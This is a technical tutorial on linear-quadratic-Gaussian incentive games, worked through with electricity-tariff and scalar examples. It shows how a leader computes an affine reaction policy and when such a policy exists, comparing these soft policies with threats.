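# Linear-quadratic-Gaussian incentive games: computing the leader's reaction policy and what it is worth to her to learn the state

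## The game, the order of moves and who knows what

A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) incentive game has two players, a leader and a follower. The leader first announces a rule for how she will react to the follower's action. The follower then chooses the action that is best for him under that rule, and the leader reacts as announced. Each player wants to minimize a cost that is quadratic in the leader's action u, the follower's action v and an unknown state θ. The state has a Gaussian distribution, and whatever the players observe about it is a linear function of it plus Gaussian noise. LQG problems often have exact solutions, so there is often a formula for the leader's best rule and for how much her cost falls when she learns more about the state.

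### Announcing a rule, then acting last

An electricity tariff is a familiar example of an incentive game. The company publishes its prices, the household uses as much electricity as it likes, and then the company bills it. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) models this situation with the company as leader and the household as follower.

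Suppose a household would use 400 kilowatt-hours a month if power were free, and that the value it puts on one more kilowatt-hour falls by 0.1 cent with each one used. After v kilowatt-hours, the next is worth 0.1 × (400 − v) cents. The company can supply only 300. If it charges a flat monthly bill, the household uses 400. If it instead announces a bill of u = F + 10v cents, where F is a fixed charge, the household stops at v = 300, where the next kilowatt-hour is worth exactly 10 cents.

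The flat bill is an action, and the company could just as well send it before the month begins. The tariff is a reaction policy, a rule that gives u as a function of v. It is affine, meaning a constant plus a gain times v, and its gain is 10 cents per unit. Ho and colleagues began with a more complicated schedule, the declining block rate, which charges the most for the first block of units and less for later blocks. They found that a two-part tariff like the one above can work just as well for the company.

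The model leaves out the household's option to refuse. In the example, 300 units are worth $75 a month to the household and cost $30, so it would rather go without power than pay a fixed charge above $45. Economists who study contracts represent this option as a participation constraint. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) note in their survey, *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, that control-theoretic versions of the game do not directly contain one.

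The Swiss transmission operator runs a scheme of this kind. It pays power plants and distribution companies for reactive power, the component of alternating current that supports voltage without delivering net energy, under a rule that depends on the voltage. The rule stays the same for long periods, while the participants respond to the grid in real time. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2026) uses the scheme as its example of a leader who may lack the measurements, computing power or contractual freedom to intervene minute by minute, and so has to build the behaviour she wants into the rule beforehand.

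### Who announces first and who acts first

Games with a leader and a follower are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Ho and colleagues define the leader as the player who declares her strategy first and is bound by it. The leader may act last, as the company does in the tariff example. The order of action is a separate matter, and they distinguish three cases.

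In the normal game the leader acts first. The follower sees her action u and then chooses his own action v, as a household does under a flat bill. In the simultaneous game neither player sees the other's action before choosing. The follower still knows the leader's policy, though, so if he has also seen everything she has seen, he can work out u, and the result is the same as if she had acted first. In the reversed game the follower acts first, and the leader sees v and responds according to her policy. Incentive games are reversed games, which are also called "reverse Stackelberg games", "inverse Stackelberg games" or "incentive problems".

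A small example from Groot and colleagues illustrates how much the order of moves can matter. The leader's cost is (v − 5)² + u² and the follower's is u² + v² − uv. Her cost would be zero at u = 0 and v = 5. In the normal game he answers any u with v = u/2, so her best choice is u = 2, which gives v = 1 and a cost to her of 20. In the reversed game she announces u = 2v − 10. His cost is then 3v² − 30v + 100, which is lowest at v = 5, so u = 0 and her cost is zero. His cost is 25, compared with 3 in the normal game.

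So the reversed game can be very good for the leader and quite bad for the follower. The leader never does worse in it than in the normal game, because she can still announce a constant u as her rule.

In the example, she could have used a cruder rule, playing u = 0 if he plays 5 and some enormous u otherwise. Ho and colleagues argue that carrying out such a threat may hurt the leader too, so the follower has reason not to believe it. Under an affine policy, her reaction changes in proportion to his departure, so small mistakes have small consequences. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2025), in *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design*, call policies that vary continuously with the follower's action "soft" and consider them easier to defend in practice than threats.

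### What the leader sees, and why it matters

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the leader to care what the follower does. His action may enter her cost directly, as consumption enters the company's generating cost. It may also reveal something he knows about the state and she does not. Groot and colleagues fairly object that his action enters her cost in the normal game too, so the first reason alone does not explain why she would want to act last. Acting last also gives her a way to influence his action.

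If the leader tries to learn from the follower's action, he may have a reason to mislead her. Ho and colleagues mention a government that wants to split the cost of a public project in proportion to what each participant gains from it. The government cannot verify the gains, and participants who expect to pay in proportion to the gains they report will underreport them. The rule therefore has to give them a reason to report truthfully.

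Which reason applies depends on the information structure, meaning what each player has observed at the moment of acting. The information is nested when the leader knows everything the follower has observed, and possibly more. For instance, he may have seen a reading s of the state, while she has seen s, a private reading s′ and his action v. Nestedness matters because the leader has to know what the follower has seen in order to know what he ought to do. If he alone observes θ, she cannot tell whether an unexpected v is a departure from what she wanted or a sensible response to θ. Velicheti and colleagues give insurance as an example of information that is not nested, because the policyholder usually knows more about his own circumstances than the insurer does.

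In the nested case, the leader knows everything the follower has observed, so she can compute in advance what he will do if he follows her plan. She then learns nothing about the state from seeing v, yet her power over him comes from seeing it. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, a plenary lecture on the field's history, calls this a "hidden" secret: redundant information lets the leader monitor the follower and penalise a deviation.

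Control theorists took most of the 1970s to see this. Von Stackelberg had described his leader and follower in 1934, for a market with two firms of which one moves first, and Başar dates the control-theoretic work on such games to a 1973 paper by Simaan and Cruz. Direct methods then failed on the closed-loop case, in which the leader keeps observing as play goes on, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no randomness. Between 1979 and 1981, Başar and Selbuz, Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, and Tolwinski independently found solutions, which surprised researchers by giving the leader the cost she would have had if the follower had cooperated fully. Ho and colleagues then explained that this happens because a leader who remembers past states can usually work out what the follower did one step earlier, so every stage contains a small reversed game. Başar had meanwhile solved the single-stage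 quadratic-Gaussian game with nested information. His *Stochastic Multicriteria Decision Problems with Multilevels of Hierarchy* (1981) covers more than two levels of hierarchy, and his *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information* (1984) allows the follower any strictly convex cost.

Papers from the 2020s make less convenient assumptions. Velicheti and colleagues let the follower know more than the leader. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), by Güçlü, Bose and Başar, the leader must learn what the follower knows from repeated play while he tries to mislead her. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) starts with a leader who does not know the players' utilities. Matt and colleagues count the payments the leader promises as a cost to her, which the older papers generally did not.

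### The scalar example

Velicheti and colleagues work with a game that has one number for each action and one for the state, and Güçlü and colleagues use it again. The costs are

leader: (θ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

follower: (θ − u − v)² + v²

For example, θ could be a shortfall of power on a winter evening, u the extra generation that the company (the leader) brings on, and v the amount by which a large customer (the follower) cuts his use. The term (θ − u − v)² is the cost of the remaining gap, which both players bear equally. The customer also bears a cost of v² for his own effort, and the company bears 2u² for its own. The term βv² measures how much the leader minds the follower's effort, and both players know β. She ignores his effort at β = 0, weighs it as he does at β = 1, and weighs it more heavily than he does when β is above 1.

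The play goes as follows:

1. The leader commits to a policy.
2. Nature draws θ from a Gaussian distribution with mean z₀ and variance σ², both of which the players know.
3. Each player observes whatever the information structure allows.
4. The follower chooses v.
5. The leader sees v and plays the u that her policy prescribes.

To see what β does, let both players know θ, and let the leader take a plain action that he cannot influence. He sets v = (θ − u)/2 and so closes half of the gap she leaves. Her own ideal, the leader-optimal outcome, is u = βθ/(3β + 2) and v = 2θ/(3β + 2), at a cost of 2βθ²/(3β + 2). If she simply plays that u, he answers with v = (β + 1)θ/(3β + 2). This is less than she wants when β is below 1 and more than she wants when β is above 1. Allowing her to pick the best plain action instead, her cost comes to 2(1 + β)θ²/(9 + β), which exceeds her ideal by

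4(β − 1)²θ² / ((9 + β)(3β + 2)).

At β = 1 the excess is zero and the leader has no use for a reaction policy. At β = 2 her cost is 0.545θ² if she acts first and 0.5θ² at her ideal. At β = 0 the corresponding costs are 0.222θ² and zero. The distance of β from 1 thus measures the conflict between the players that a reaction policy has to overcome.

The example also shows that her commitment binds only if he departs from her plan. Once he has acted, her best u is (θ − v)/3. At the leader-optimal v, this equals βθ/(3β + 2), the leader-optimal u, so she has no reason to go back on her announcement if he does what she planned. If he does something else, she would rather not follow the announced policy, and the policy works because he believes that she will.

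### Why quadratic costs and Gaussian noise give formulas

The derivative of a quadratic is linear, so the best action solves a linear equation. Say the leader announces u = c + av, with a constant c and a gain a. The follower's cost is then (θ − c − (1 + a)v)² + v², and setting its derivative to zero gives

v = (1 + a)(θ − c) / ((1 + a)² + 1).

For any gain, his response is a fixed multiple of θ − c. If the penalty on his effort were v⁴ instead of v², he would have to solve a cubic equation, and his response would not be proportional to θ − c. In the scalar example, the leader can find a gain that brings him to her ideal whenever β is positive. With several actions and observations, one has to check that such a gain exists.

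Now suppose the players do not know θ and have only seen a signal s. Write z₁ for the mean of θ given s and σ₁² for the variance that remains. If both actions depend on s alone, then

E[(θ − u − v)² | s] = (z₁ − u − v)² + σ₁².

The remaining variance does not depend on u or v, so the players can replace θ with z₁ and solve the problem as if they knew the state. This substitution fails when the follower sees θ itself, because v then depends on the part of θ that the leader cannot see, and her ignorance adds a further loss.

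All of this would be of little use if z₁ were a complicated function of s, and here the Gaussian assumption earns its keep. Let the signal be s = θ + w, where the noise w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² and is independent of θ. By Bayes' rule the density of θ given s is proportional to the density of θ times the density of the noise that would have produced s. Its exponent is

−(θ − z₀)²/(2σ²) − (s − θ)²/(2τ²).

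This is again a quadratic in θ, so the distribution given s is again Gaussian. The coefficient of θ² is −½(1/σ² + 1/τ²), which gives the remaining variance, and the coefficient of θ is z₀/σ² + s/τ². Completing the square yields

σ₁² = σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)

z₁ = z₀ + K(s − z₀), with K = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The new mean moves from the old one towards the signal by a fraction K, which is close to 1 for a precise signal and close to 0 for a poor one. The remaining variance does not depend on s, so the players know before the signal arrives how much it will reduce their uncertainty. With other distributions, the conditional mean may not be linear in s. For example, if θ were +1 or −1 with equal probability, it would be tanh(s/τ²), and the quantities computed from it would be nonlinear too.

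If z₀ = 10, σ² = 4, τ² = 1 and the signal is s = 13, then K = 0.8, the conditional mean is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4, and the remaining variance is 0.8. Before the signal arrives, the conditional mean is random with variance Kσ² = 3.2, which is the part of the original variance of 4 that the signal removes. At β = 2, the leader-optimal actions, with 12.4 in place of θ, are u = v = 3.1, and the leader's expected cost is 12.4²/2 + 0.8 = 77.68. If she knew for certain that θ was 12.4, her cost would be 0.8 lower.

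Further observations are handled in the same way. Başar's 1984 paper contains an example in which θ and two separate noises, w and w′, all have mean zero and variance 1. Both players see s = θ + w, so the conditional mean of θ is s/2 and the remaining variance is 1/2. The leader also sees a private signal s′ = θ + w′. From s she would predict s′ to be s/2, so her new information is the difference y = s′ − s/2. With it her estimate becomes s/2 + y/3 and the remaining variance falls to 1/3. For vectors, the weights are matrices. If the state has mean zero and covariance Σ, and the reading is Hθ plus noise of covariance Λ, the conditional mean is ΣHᵀ(HΣHᵀ + Λ)⁻¹ times the reading. In both the scalar and vector cases, the leader can split what she knows into the part she shares with the follower and a remainder that is statistically independent of it.

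## Computing the leader's policy in three steps

The leader has to choose a whole function, and each change to the function changes the follower's answer. Minimising her cost over all reaction policies directly is therefore hard, even when both costs are quadratic. Ho and colleagues take a detour in three steps:

1. Find the actions the leader would pick for both players if the follower simply cooperated.
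2. Work out how the follower answers an affine policy built around that plan.
3. Choose the gain that makes the plan his own best choice.

When information is nested, no policy can bring the leader's cost below that of the leader-optimal outcome. Whatever policy she announces, the follower's response is a function of his reading s. Substituting that response into her policy makes her action a function of s and her private reading s′. Two cooperating players could have chosen the same pair of functions. An affine policy that reaches the leader-optimal outcome is therefore optimal among all policies.

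### Step 1: the leader-optimal outcome

Suppose first that both players know θ. In the scalar example the leader's cost is (θ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv². Setting its derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives

θ − u − v = 2u and θ − u − v = βv.

The left side is the gap that remains. At the optimum it equals the marginal cost of closing it with her effort, and also the marginal cost, to her, of closing it with his. Hence u = βv/2, and substituting this into either equation yields the leader-optimal actions already given,

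u* = βθ/(3β + 2), v* = 2θ/(3β + 2).

The gap is then 2βθ/(3β + 2), and the three terms of her cost add up to 2βθ²/(3β + 2). From here on, starred symbols refer to the plan.

When the players have only noisy readings, the minimisation is over functions, where u may depend on s and s′ but v may depend only on s. Decision theorists call players who share one cost but have different information a team. A team is static if no player's action changes what another observes. The incentive game is not static, because the leader sees v. Step 1 removes v from her information, which is harmless when the information is nested.

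The natural conditions for an optimum are that neither player could do better by changing his or her own policy alone:

E[∂c/∂u | s, s′] = 0 and E[∂c/∂v | s] = 0,

where c is the leader's cost. In some teams these conditions hold at a bad solution. If everyone drives on the side of the road with the worse surface, nobody gains by switching alone. Roy Radner proved in 1962 that this cannot happen in a static team whose cost is smooth and strictly convex, given a technical condition. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits him with the first result connecting such stationary policies to the global optimum, and adds that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed the technical condition, which had excluded some applications. With a quadratic cost, and readings that are linear in a Gaussian state plus Gaussian noise, the solution is unique and linear,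 as *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) states it for variables with zero mean. Nonzero means add constants and make it affine.

*Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives a short proof that linear policies are optimal. Completing the square turns the expected cost into a constant plus a weighted squared distance between the actions played and the actions that would be ideal if everyone saw θ. Policies that are linear in the readings form a linear subspace, so the best of them is the projection of the ideal actions onto that subspace. Because it is a projection, each player's component of the weighted error is uncorrelated with that player's own reading. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so this component is also uncorrelated with every nonlinear function of the reading, and no nonlinear policy can lower the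 expected cost further.

Sanjari, Bose and Başar (2023), in *Signaling-based Robust Incentive Designs with Randomized Monitoring*, give an example with noisy signals. The leader's cost is ru² + q(u + v + θ)², with r and q positive, so the actions now have to cancel the state. The readings are the familiar pair, s = θ + w for both players and s′ = θ + w′ for the leader alone, with every variance equal to 1. (Their leader sees the follower's reading and action only some of the time, but the plan does not depend on that.)

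Given both readings, the mean of θ is (s + s′)/3, and given s alone it is s/2. The leader's condition is therefore

u = −(q/(r + q)) (v + (s + s′)/3).

Averaging this over s′, for a given s, gives E[u | s] = −(q/(r + q)) (v + s/2). The follower's condition is E[u | s] = −(v + s/2). Since r is positive, the fraction q/(r + q) is below 1, and both equations can hold only if v + s/2 = 0. So

v* = −s/2,

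and putting this back into the leader's condition,

u* = −(q/(3(r + q))) s′ + (q/(6(r + q))) s.

Under this plan, the leader's action is −(q/(r + q)) × y/3, where y = s′ − s/2 is the new information that only she has. The follower cancels everything that s predicts, since his effort adds nothing to her cost, and she cancels part of what y adds to that prediction. Her expected cost is q/3 + rq/(6(r + q)). At r = q = 1/3 this is 5/36, or 0.139, the optimal cost that Sanjari and colleagues report for a variant with those weights.

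The same two conditions solve the vector case. Write the leader's cost as

½uᵀAu + uᵀBv + ½vᵀCv + uᵀMθ + vᵀNθ,

strictly convex in u and v together. Then

v* = −(C − BᵀA⁻¹B)⁻¹ (N − BᵀA⁻¹M) E[θ | s]

u* = −A⁻¹ (Bv* + M E[θ | s, s′]).

The scalar example has A = 6, B = 2, C = 2 + 2β and M = N = −2, and the formulas give the plan found above.

### Steps 2 and 3: the follower's answer and the gain

The leader now announces u = u* + Q(v − v*), and step 3 is to find the gain Q. If the follower plays v*, the leader plays u*.

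In the scalar example the follower's cost is (θ − u − v)² + v². One more unit of effort from him closes the gap by 1 + Q units, one by his own action and Q by her reaction. He therefore stops where

(1 + Q)(θ − u − v) = v.

On the leader's plan the gap equals βv*. He stops exactly there if (1 + Q)β = 1, that is, if

Q = (1 − β)/β,

which is the gain Velicheti and colleagues use.

For example, if β = 0.5 and θ = 7, the plan is u* = 1 and v* = 4, which leaves a gap of 2, and the leader's cost is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14. The gain is 1, so the policy is u = 1 + (v − 4) = v − 3. If the follower plays 4, his cost is 4 + 16 = 20. If he plays 3, the leader plays 0, the gap is 4 and his cost is 25. If he plays 5, she plays 2, the gap is 0 and his cost is 25.

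If she had fixed u = 1 without reacting, he would have played 3. Under the policy he plays 4, because she matches each unit he adds and so each one closes the gap by two. With a weaker reaction, Q = 0.5, he plays 3.69, and with a stronger one, Q = 2, he plays 4.2. The policy lowers her cost to 14 and raises his to 20, compared with 15.5 and 17.4 if she acted first and chose her best fixed action.

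The table gives the results for three values of β, with actions as multiples of θ and costs as multiples of θ².

| β | u* | v* | his answer to a fixed u* | gain Q | leader's cost | follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/2 | 0.500 | 0.313 |

At β = 1 the leader does not need to react to v. Her cost is the follower's cost plus 2u², so for any fixed u the same v is best for both. She announces u = θ/5, and he chooses the v she wants. At β = 2 the gain is negative. She withdraws half a unit for every unit he adds, which halves the effect of his effort and reduces his incentive to make it. As β falls towards zero the gain grows without limit, and at β = 0 no finite gain works.

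The gain does not depend on θ, so it stays the same if both players see only a common signal.

### A line that touches the follower's contour

*Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, by Zheng and Başar (1982), gives a geometric account of step 3 that applies to any smooth, strictly convex follower cost. In a plane with v on one axis and u on the other, a contour of the follower's cost runs through the plan (u*, v*). The action pairs he prefers to the plan lie inside this contour and form a convex region. In the numerical example, the contour is the ellipse (7 − u − v)² + v² = 20.

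An affine policy is a straight line through the plan. By announcing it, the leader confines the follower to the line, and he picks the point he likes best. If the line cuts into the ellipse, he will move to a point inside, which he prefers to the plan. If the line is tangent to the ellipse, every other point on it lies outside, so the plan is the best he can do. Step 3 therefore finds the tangent, and the gain is its slope. For the ellipse at u = 1 and v = 4, the slope is 1.

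The follower's best response is unique because the region is strictly convex, so a tangent line touches it at only one point. If the boundary had a flat stretch through the plan, the follower would be indifferent along a whole segment of the line, and some points on that segment could be bad for the leader. Zheng and Başar note that it is enough for the region to be convex everywhere and strictly convex near the plan.

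In symbols, let g be the gradient of the follower's expected cost with respect to u, and h its gradient with respect to v, both taken at the plan and conditional on what he has observed. Moving along the line by a small step dv changes u by Q dv, and his cost must not change to first order. This requires

Qᵀg + h = 0.

With one action each, the solution is Q = −h/g. In the scalar example g = −2βv* and h = 2(1 − β)v*, and the ratio gives (1 − β)/β again. With several actions, Başar gives the solution

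Q = −g hᵀ / ‖g‖²

in his 1984 paper (he defines the gain with the opposite sign). It requires g to be nonzero, meaning that the follower's cost has to respond to a small change in the leader's action. When she has more than one action, the condition leaves some of the gain free, and many policies work.

Zheng and Başar show this freedom in a control problem where the follower steers a system from time 0 to 1 and the leader steers it from 1 to 2, having seen its state only at the changeover. Either of two rules gets the follower to follow the plan. If his accumulated influence on the state is one unit above plan, the leader can lower her control by 0.692 throughout her turn, or she can vary the correction over time, making it largest when he minds it most.

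Steps 2 and 3 do not use the leader's cost. The tangent exists for any target pair where g is nonzero. She could pick a plan because it is fair, or because a regulator prescribed it, and the same formula would give the gain.

The gain in the scalar example is constant because g and h are both proportional to θ, which cancels from their ratio. In general, the gain depends on the players' information. Ho and colleagues give an example with two independent zero-mean state variables, x₁ and x₂, where the leader sees both and the follower sees only x₂. Written as costs instead of payoffs, the leader's objective is ½u² − uv + v² − x₁u − x₂v and the follower's is 2v² + v − (x₁ + x₂)v − bu, where b is a constant. The plan is v* = x₂ and u* = x₁ + x₂. At the plan, the follower's expected marginal cost of effort is 3x₂ + 1, and each unit of the leader's action lowers his cost by b. The gain therefore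 has to be (1 + 3x₂)/b, so the policy contains the product of x₂ and v and is affine in his action but not in the readings.

### When the leader has a private signal

The follower does not know y when he acts, so he responds to the average of what the leader might do. Let g(y) be the gradient of his expected cost with respect to u, given both s and y, while h is still conditional on s alone. His first-order condition at the plan becomes

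E[Q(y)ᵀ g(y) | s] + h = 0,

and Başar's solution is

Q(y) = −g(y) hᵀ / E[‖g(y)‖² | s].

The gain can now depend on the leader's private information even though the follower cannot see it. The condition restricts only an average over y, so it usually has many solutions, even when the leader and follower have one action each.

Başar's numerical example shows two of them. The readings are the same as before, and y has variance 3/2. The follower's cost is

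½u² + uv + 2v² + uθ + 2vθ.

Başar leaves the coefficients of the plan open. Suppose the leader wants u* = s + 2y/3 and v* = s/2. The mean of θ given s and y is s/2 + y/3, so

g(y) = u* + v* + s/2 + y/3 = 2s + y

h = E[u* | s] + 4v* + 2 × s/2 = 4s.

The general formula then gives

Q = −4s(2s + y) / (4s² + 3/2),

which is nonlinear in both readings. But the constant Q = −2 also satisfies the condition, because the average of −2(2s + y) over y is −4s. The policy with Q = −2 is linear in s, y and v together. Başar had a reason to expect it to work. Without the private signal, −2 is the only gain that does the job, and since y is independent of everything the follower knows, its arrival should not force the leader to change how she reacts to him.

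The leader does equally well under both policies if the follower keeps to the plan, but they differ in how strongly she reacts when he departs from it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Başar's formula has the smallest mean square of all the gains that induce him to keep to the plan. At s = 1 its mean square is 2.9, against 4 for the constant gain. A leader who wants a simple rule would still choose the constant gain.

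There are plans for which the constant is not available, and the noisy-signal example of Sanjari and colleagues is one. Their follower has the cost r′v² + q′(u + v + θ)², with r′ and q′ positive. On the plan he cancels everything that s predicts, so given s the expected value of u + v + θ is zero. A reaction that is the same for every y therefore has no first-order effect on his cost, and his own effort still costs him something, so he does less than planned. The paper prints a gain that does not depend on y, but its denominator is

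−1/2 + q/(6(r + q)) + ½(1 − q/(3(r + q))),

which is zero for every r and q.

Başar's formula still works, because g(y) is zero only on average. Given both readings, the expected value of u + v + θ on the plan is ry/(3(r + q)), so g(y) = 2q′ry/(3(r + q)). The other gradient is h = 2r′v* = −r′s. This gives

Q = (r′(r + q)/(q′r)) × s × y.

With all four weights equal to 1, the policy is u = −y/6 + 2sy(v + s/2). At v = −s/2, half the derivative of the follower's expected cost with respect to v is −s/2 + E[(1 + 2sy)(y/6)]. Since E[y²] = 3/2, this equals −s/2 + s/2 = 0, so the follower's first-order condition holds.

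Under the plan, the leader offsets part of the surprise y. If the follower does less than his share, she offsets less of it, and the remaining imbalance, which also adds to his loss, becomes larger on average. She influences him through the variance of the outcome because she has no first-order influence through its mean.

### Affine policies and threats

The leader could also achieve her plan with a threat. In the talk abstract *Inducement of Behavior via Soft Policies*, Başar (2025) dismisses threats as neither very interesting mathematically nor practical. The example with β = 0.5 and θ = 7 quantifies the difference.

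The threat need not be severe. If she promises u = 1 when he plays exactly 4 and u = 0.6 otherwise, his best deviation is v = 3.2, which gives him a cost of 20.48, compared with 20 for complying. So he complies, and her cost is 14, as under the affine policy.

The two policies come apart when he cannot hit his target exactly. Suppose his action differs from the one he intends by a random error with standard deviation 0.1. Under the affine policy he still aims for 4, because the error adds only a constant to his expected cost. If the error is e, the leader's cost is

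(2 − 2e)² + 2(1 + e)² + ½(4 + e)² = 14 + 6.5e².

The terms in e cancel because the plan minimises her cost, so a small error does only second-order damage. Her expected cost is 14.07.

Under the threat, the follower misses 4 every time, so the leader punishes him whatever he does. He therefore takes u = 0.6 as given and aims for 3.2. Her cost is about 16.1, higher than the 15.5 she could have had by acting first. She could leave actions within some distance of 4 unpunished, but then he would aim for the lower part of that range, because he prefers to play 3 when u = 1.

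After a departure, carrying out either policy also costs the leader more than taking her best action, which is (7 − v)/3. If the follower plays 3.9, the affine policy costs her 0.05 more than that best action, and the threat of 0.6 costs her 0.56 more. A harsher threat of u = −10 would raise her total cost from 14 to 379. If he plays 3, a larger departure, the affine policy costs her 5.3 more than her best action, while the threat of 0.6 costs her only 1.6 more. The affine policy is therefore more believable than the threat for small departures, which are the ones that happen by mistake.

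The one advantage of threats is that they require less precise knowledge of the follower's cost. The affine gain is a ratio of his gradients, so the leader needs to know his cost precisely to compute it. If his effort cost him 1.5v² and she still used the gain computed for v², he would play 3.64 and her cost would be 14.9. If she instead threatened to play u = 0 after any departure from v = 4, he would play exactly 4 for any weight on v² between about 0.15 and 1.66, provided he believed her and could hit 4 exactly.

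## Checking that an affine policy exists

Step 3 gives the equation Qᵀg + h = 0 for the gain. This equation may have no solution, and even when it has one, the follower may prefer another point on the leader's line. Ho and colleagues call a game linearly incentive-controllable if some affine policy makes the leader-optimal outcome the follower's own best choice.

Five conditions together guarantee that an affine policy exists. Zheng and Başar proved this for games without randomness. Başar (1984) showed that, under mild restrictions, a policy affine in v exists when the state is random and the information is nested, although the policy generally depends nonlinearly on the readings.

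| Condition | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|
| The follower's cost is strictly convex in u and v together | His cost is flat, or curves downwards, along the leader's line |
| The leader sees v exactly | He can change something that matters to her without changing what she sees |
| Information is nested | The planned action v* depends on something only he has seen |
| The leader's action has no limits | The plan, or her reaction to some v, lies outside the range of u |
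| The gradient g of his expected cost in u is nonzero at the plan | The formula for the gain has a zero denominator, or the gain explodes as some parameter changes |

A game that fails one of these checks may still have an affine policy, and some failures matter much more than others.

### Convexity and what the leader sees

Strict convexity in both actions is more than the leader needs. The follower's cost only has to curve upwards along the line she announces:

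f_vv + 2Q f_uv + Q² f_uu > 0,

where f is his expected cost and the subscripts mark second derivatives. Ho and colleagues assume only this. In their example with two state variables, the follower's cost is linear in u, so it is not strictly convex in the two actions together, and the affine policy works anyway.

The leader cannot skip the check, because the equation for the gain can hold at a maximum of the follower's cost as well as at a minimum. Suppose his cost is v² − u² and the leader plans u = 1 and v = 2. Then g = −2 and h = 4, which gives a gain of 2. On the line u = 1 + 2(v − 2), his cost is 3 − 3(v − 2)². The plan maximizes his cost on this line, so he would move as far from it as he could.

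The second condition fails if, for example, the customer cuts his use at two sites, by v₁ and v₂, and the company's meter records only the total y = v₁ + v₂. Suppose his cost is (θ − u − y)² + v₁² + 3v₂² and hers is (θ − u − y)² + 2u² + v₁² + v₂². If she saw both cuts, she would have him split the total evenly, and her cost would be 0.286θ². Since she sees only the total, he makes three quarters of any cut at the first site, where his cost is lower, whatever policy she announces.

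Zheng and Başar handle this by substituting the follower's own choice of split into both costs, which leaves a game in u and y. They proved that his cost in this game is still strictly convex, so the three steps apply again. In the example, the total effort costs him 0.75y² and her 0.625y². The new plan is u = 0.161θ and y = 0.516θ, the gain is 0.2, and her cost is 0.323θ². The cruder meter adds 0.037θ² to her cost, and no policy based on the total can avoid this increase.

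Random errors in the meter need a different treatment. So does a follower who knows more about the state than the leader does.

### A gradient of zero

In the scalar example the gain (1 − β)/β is 9 at β = 0.1 and 99 at β = 0.01. At β = 0 the plan is u = 0 and v = θ, so the follower closes the whole gap. The square of the gap is flat at zero, so a small change in u has no first-order effect on his cost. His marginal cost of effort is still 2θ, and no finite gain can offset it.

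In the picture of the line and the contour, the contour is vertical at this plan. Its tangent is the line v = θ, which assigns no u to any other v, so it is not a policy. *Existence Conditions for an Optimal Affine Leader Function* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) turns this observation into a necessary and sufficient condition for games without randomness. Suppose that the region of outcomes the follower likes at least as well as the plan is convex, and strictly convex near the plan. Suppose also that his cost is differentiable there and neither action has limits. Then an affine policy that reaches the plan exists if and only if the gradient of his cost in u is nonzero at the plan. Zheng and Başar had already proved the "if" direction.

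The leader can still get close to her ideal. If she uses a gain Q together with the best constant for that gain, her cost at β = 0 comes to

2θ² / (1 + 2(2 + Q)²).

This is 0.222θ² without any reaction, 0.027θ² at Q = 4 and 0.008θ² at Q = 9. It approaches zero and never gets there.

High gains also increase the effect of the follower's mistakes on the leader's cost. An error e in his action adds ((1 + Q)² + 2Q²)e² to her cost, or 262e² at Q = 9. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1θ, the added cost averages 2.6θ², more than ten times her cost from acting first. With errors of that size, her best gain is only about 0.9, and her cost is 0.165θ².

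She can still achieve the plan with a threat, by promising u = 0 if he plays exactly θ and u = −θ/2 otherwise. His cost is then θ² if he complies and at least 1.125θ² if he deviates, so he complies and her cost is zero. The threat works because large changes in u raise his cost, even though small ones do not.

In the first numerical example of Ho and colleagues, the follower's cost contains the leader's action u only through the term −bu. At b = 0 her action does not affect his cost, so neither an affine policy nor a threat can influence him. A leader who finds a gradient of zero should therefore next check whether a large change in u would affect the follower's cost. If it would not, she needs a different instrument.

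### A gradient that is zero only on average

The noisy-signal example of Sanjari and colleagues, in which the printed gain has a denominator of zero, is a case of the same failure. The follower's action enters the leader's cost only through the shared loss q(u + v + θ)². Her own first-order condition for v is therefore

E[u + v + θ | s] = 0.

The follower's expected gradient with respect to u is a multiple of the same expectation, so it is zero at the leader's plan for any weights. With r = 2 and the other weights equal to 1, the game is the scalar example with β = 0 and the sign of θ reversed.

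The existence theorem of Sanjari and colleagues assumes that the follower's expected gradient, given his own reading, is nonzero. They present this game as one to which the theorem applies, but the assumption fails here. The leader-optimal outcome can still be achieved, because the assumption is stronger than necessary. Their later theorem, about followers whose cost the leader knows imperfectly, assumes only that the gradient is nonzero given both readings, which holds here except when the private surprise y is zero.

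The repaired gain from the previous section, which is proportional to s × y, makes use of this. How large it has to be depends on the quality of the leader's private reading. Let the noise in that reading have variance t instead of 1. With all four weights equal to 1, the root-mean-square gain becomes

|s| √(2 + 4t).

This is 2.4|s| at t = 1 and 20|s| at t = 100. The gain grows without bound as the private reading becomes useless, just as it does in the scalar example when β falls to zero.

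The later example in the same paper does not have this problem. There the follower wants u + v + θ to equal 2, the leader still wants it to equal 0, and θ has mean 1. Under her plan the sum is zero on average, so he always wants it to be larger. With the example's weights, the expected gradient is −2 for every s. If the leader always sees his reading and action, a gain of −(s + 5)/4, which does not depend on y, satisfies his first-order condition.

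### How simple the gain can be

A leader may want a gain that she can write down once and leave alone. Ho and colleagues worked out when that is possible by counting equations. Let the leader have n actions and the follower k, and let their shared reading s have m components. With quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, both gradients at the plan are affine in s:

g = g₀ + Gs, h = h₀ + Hs.

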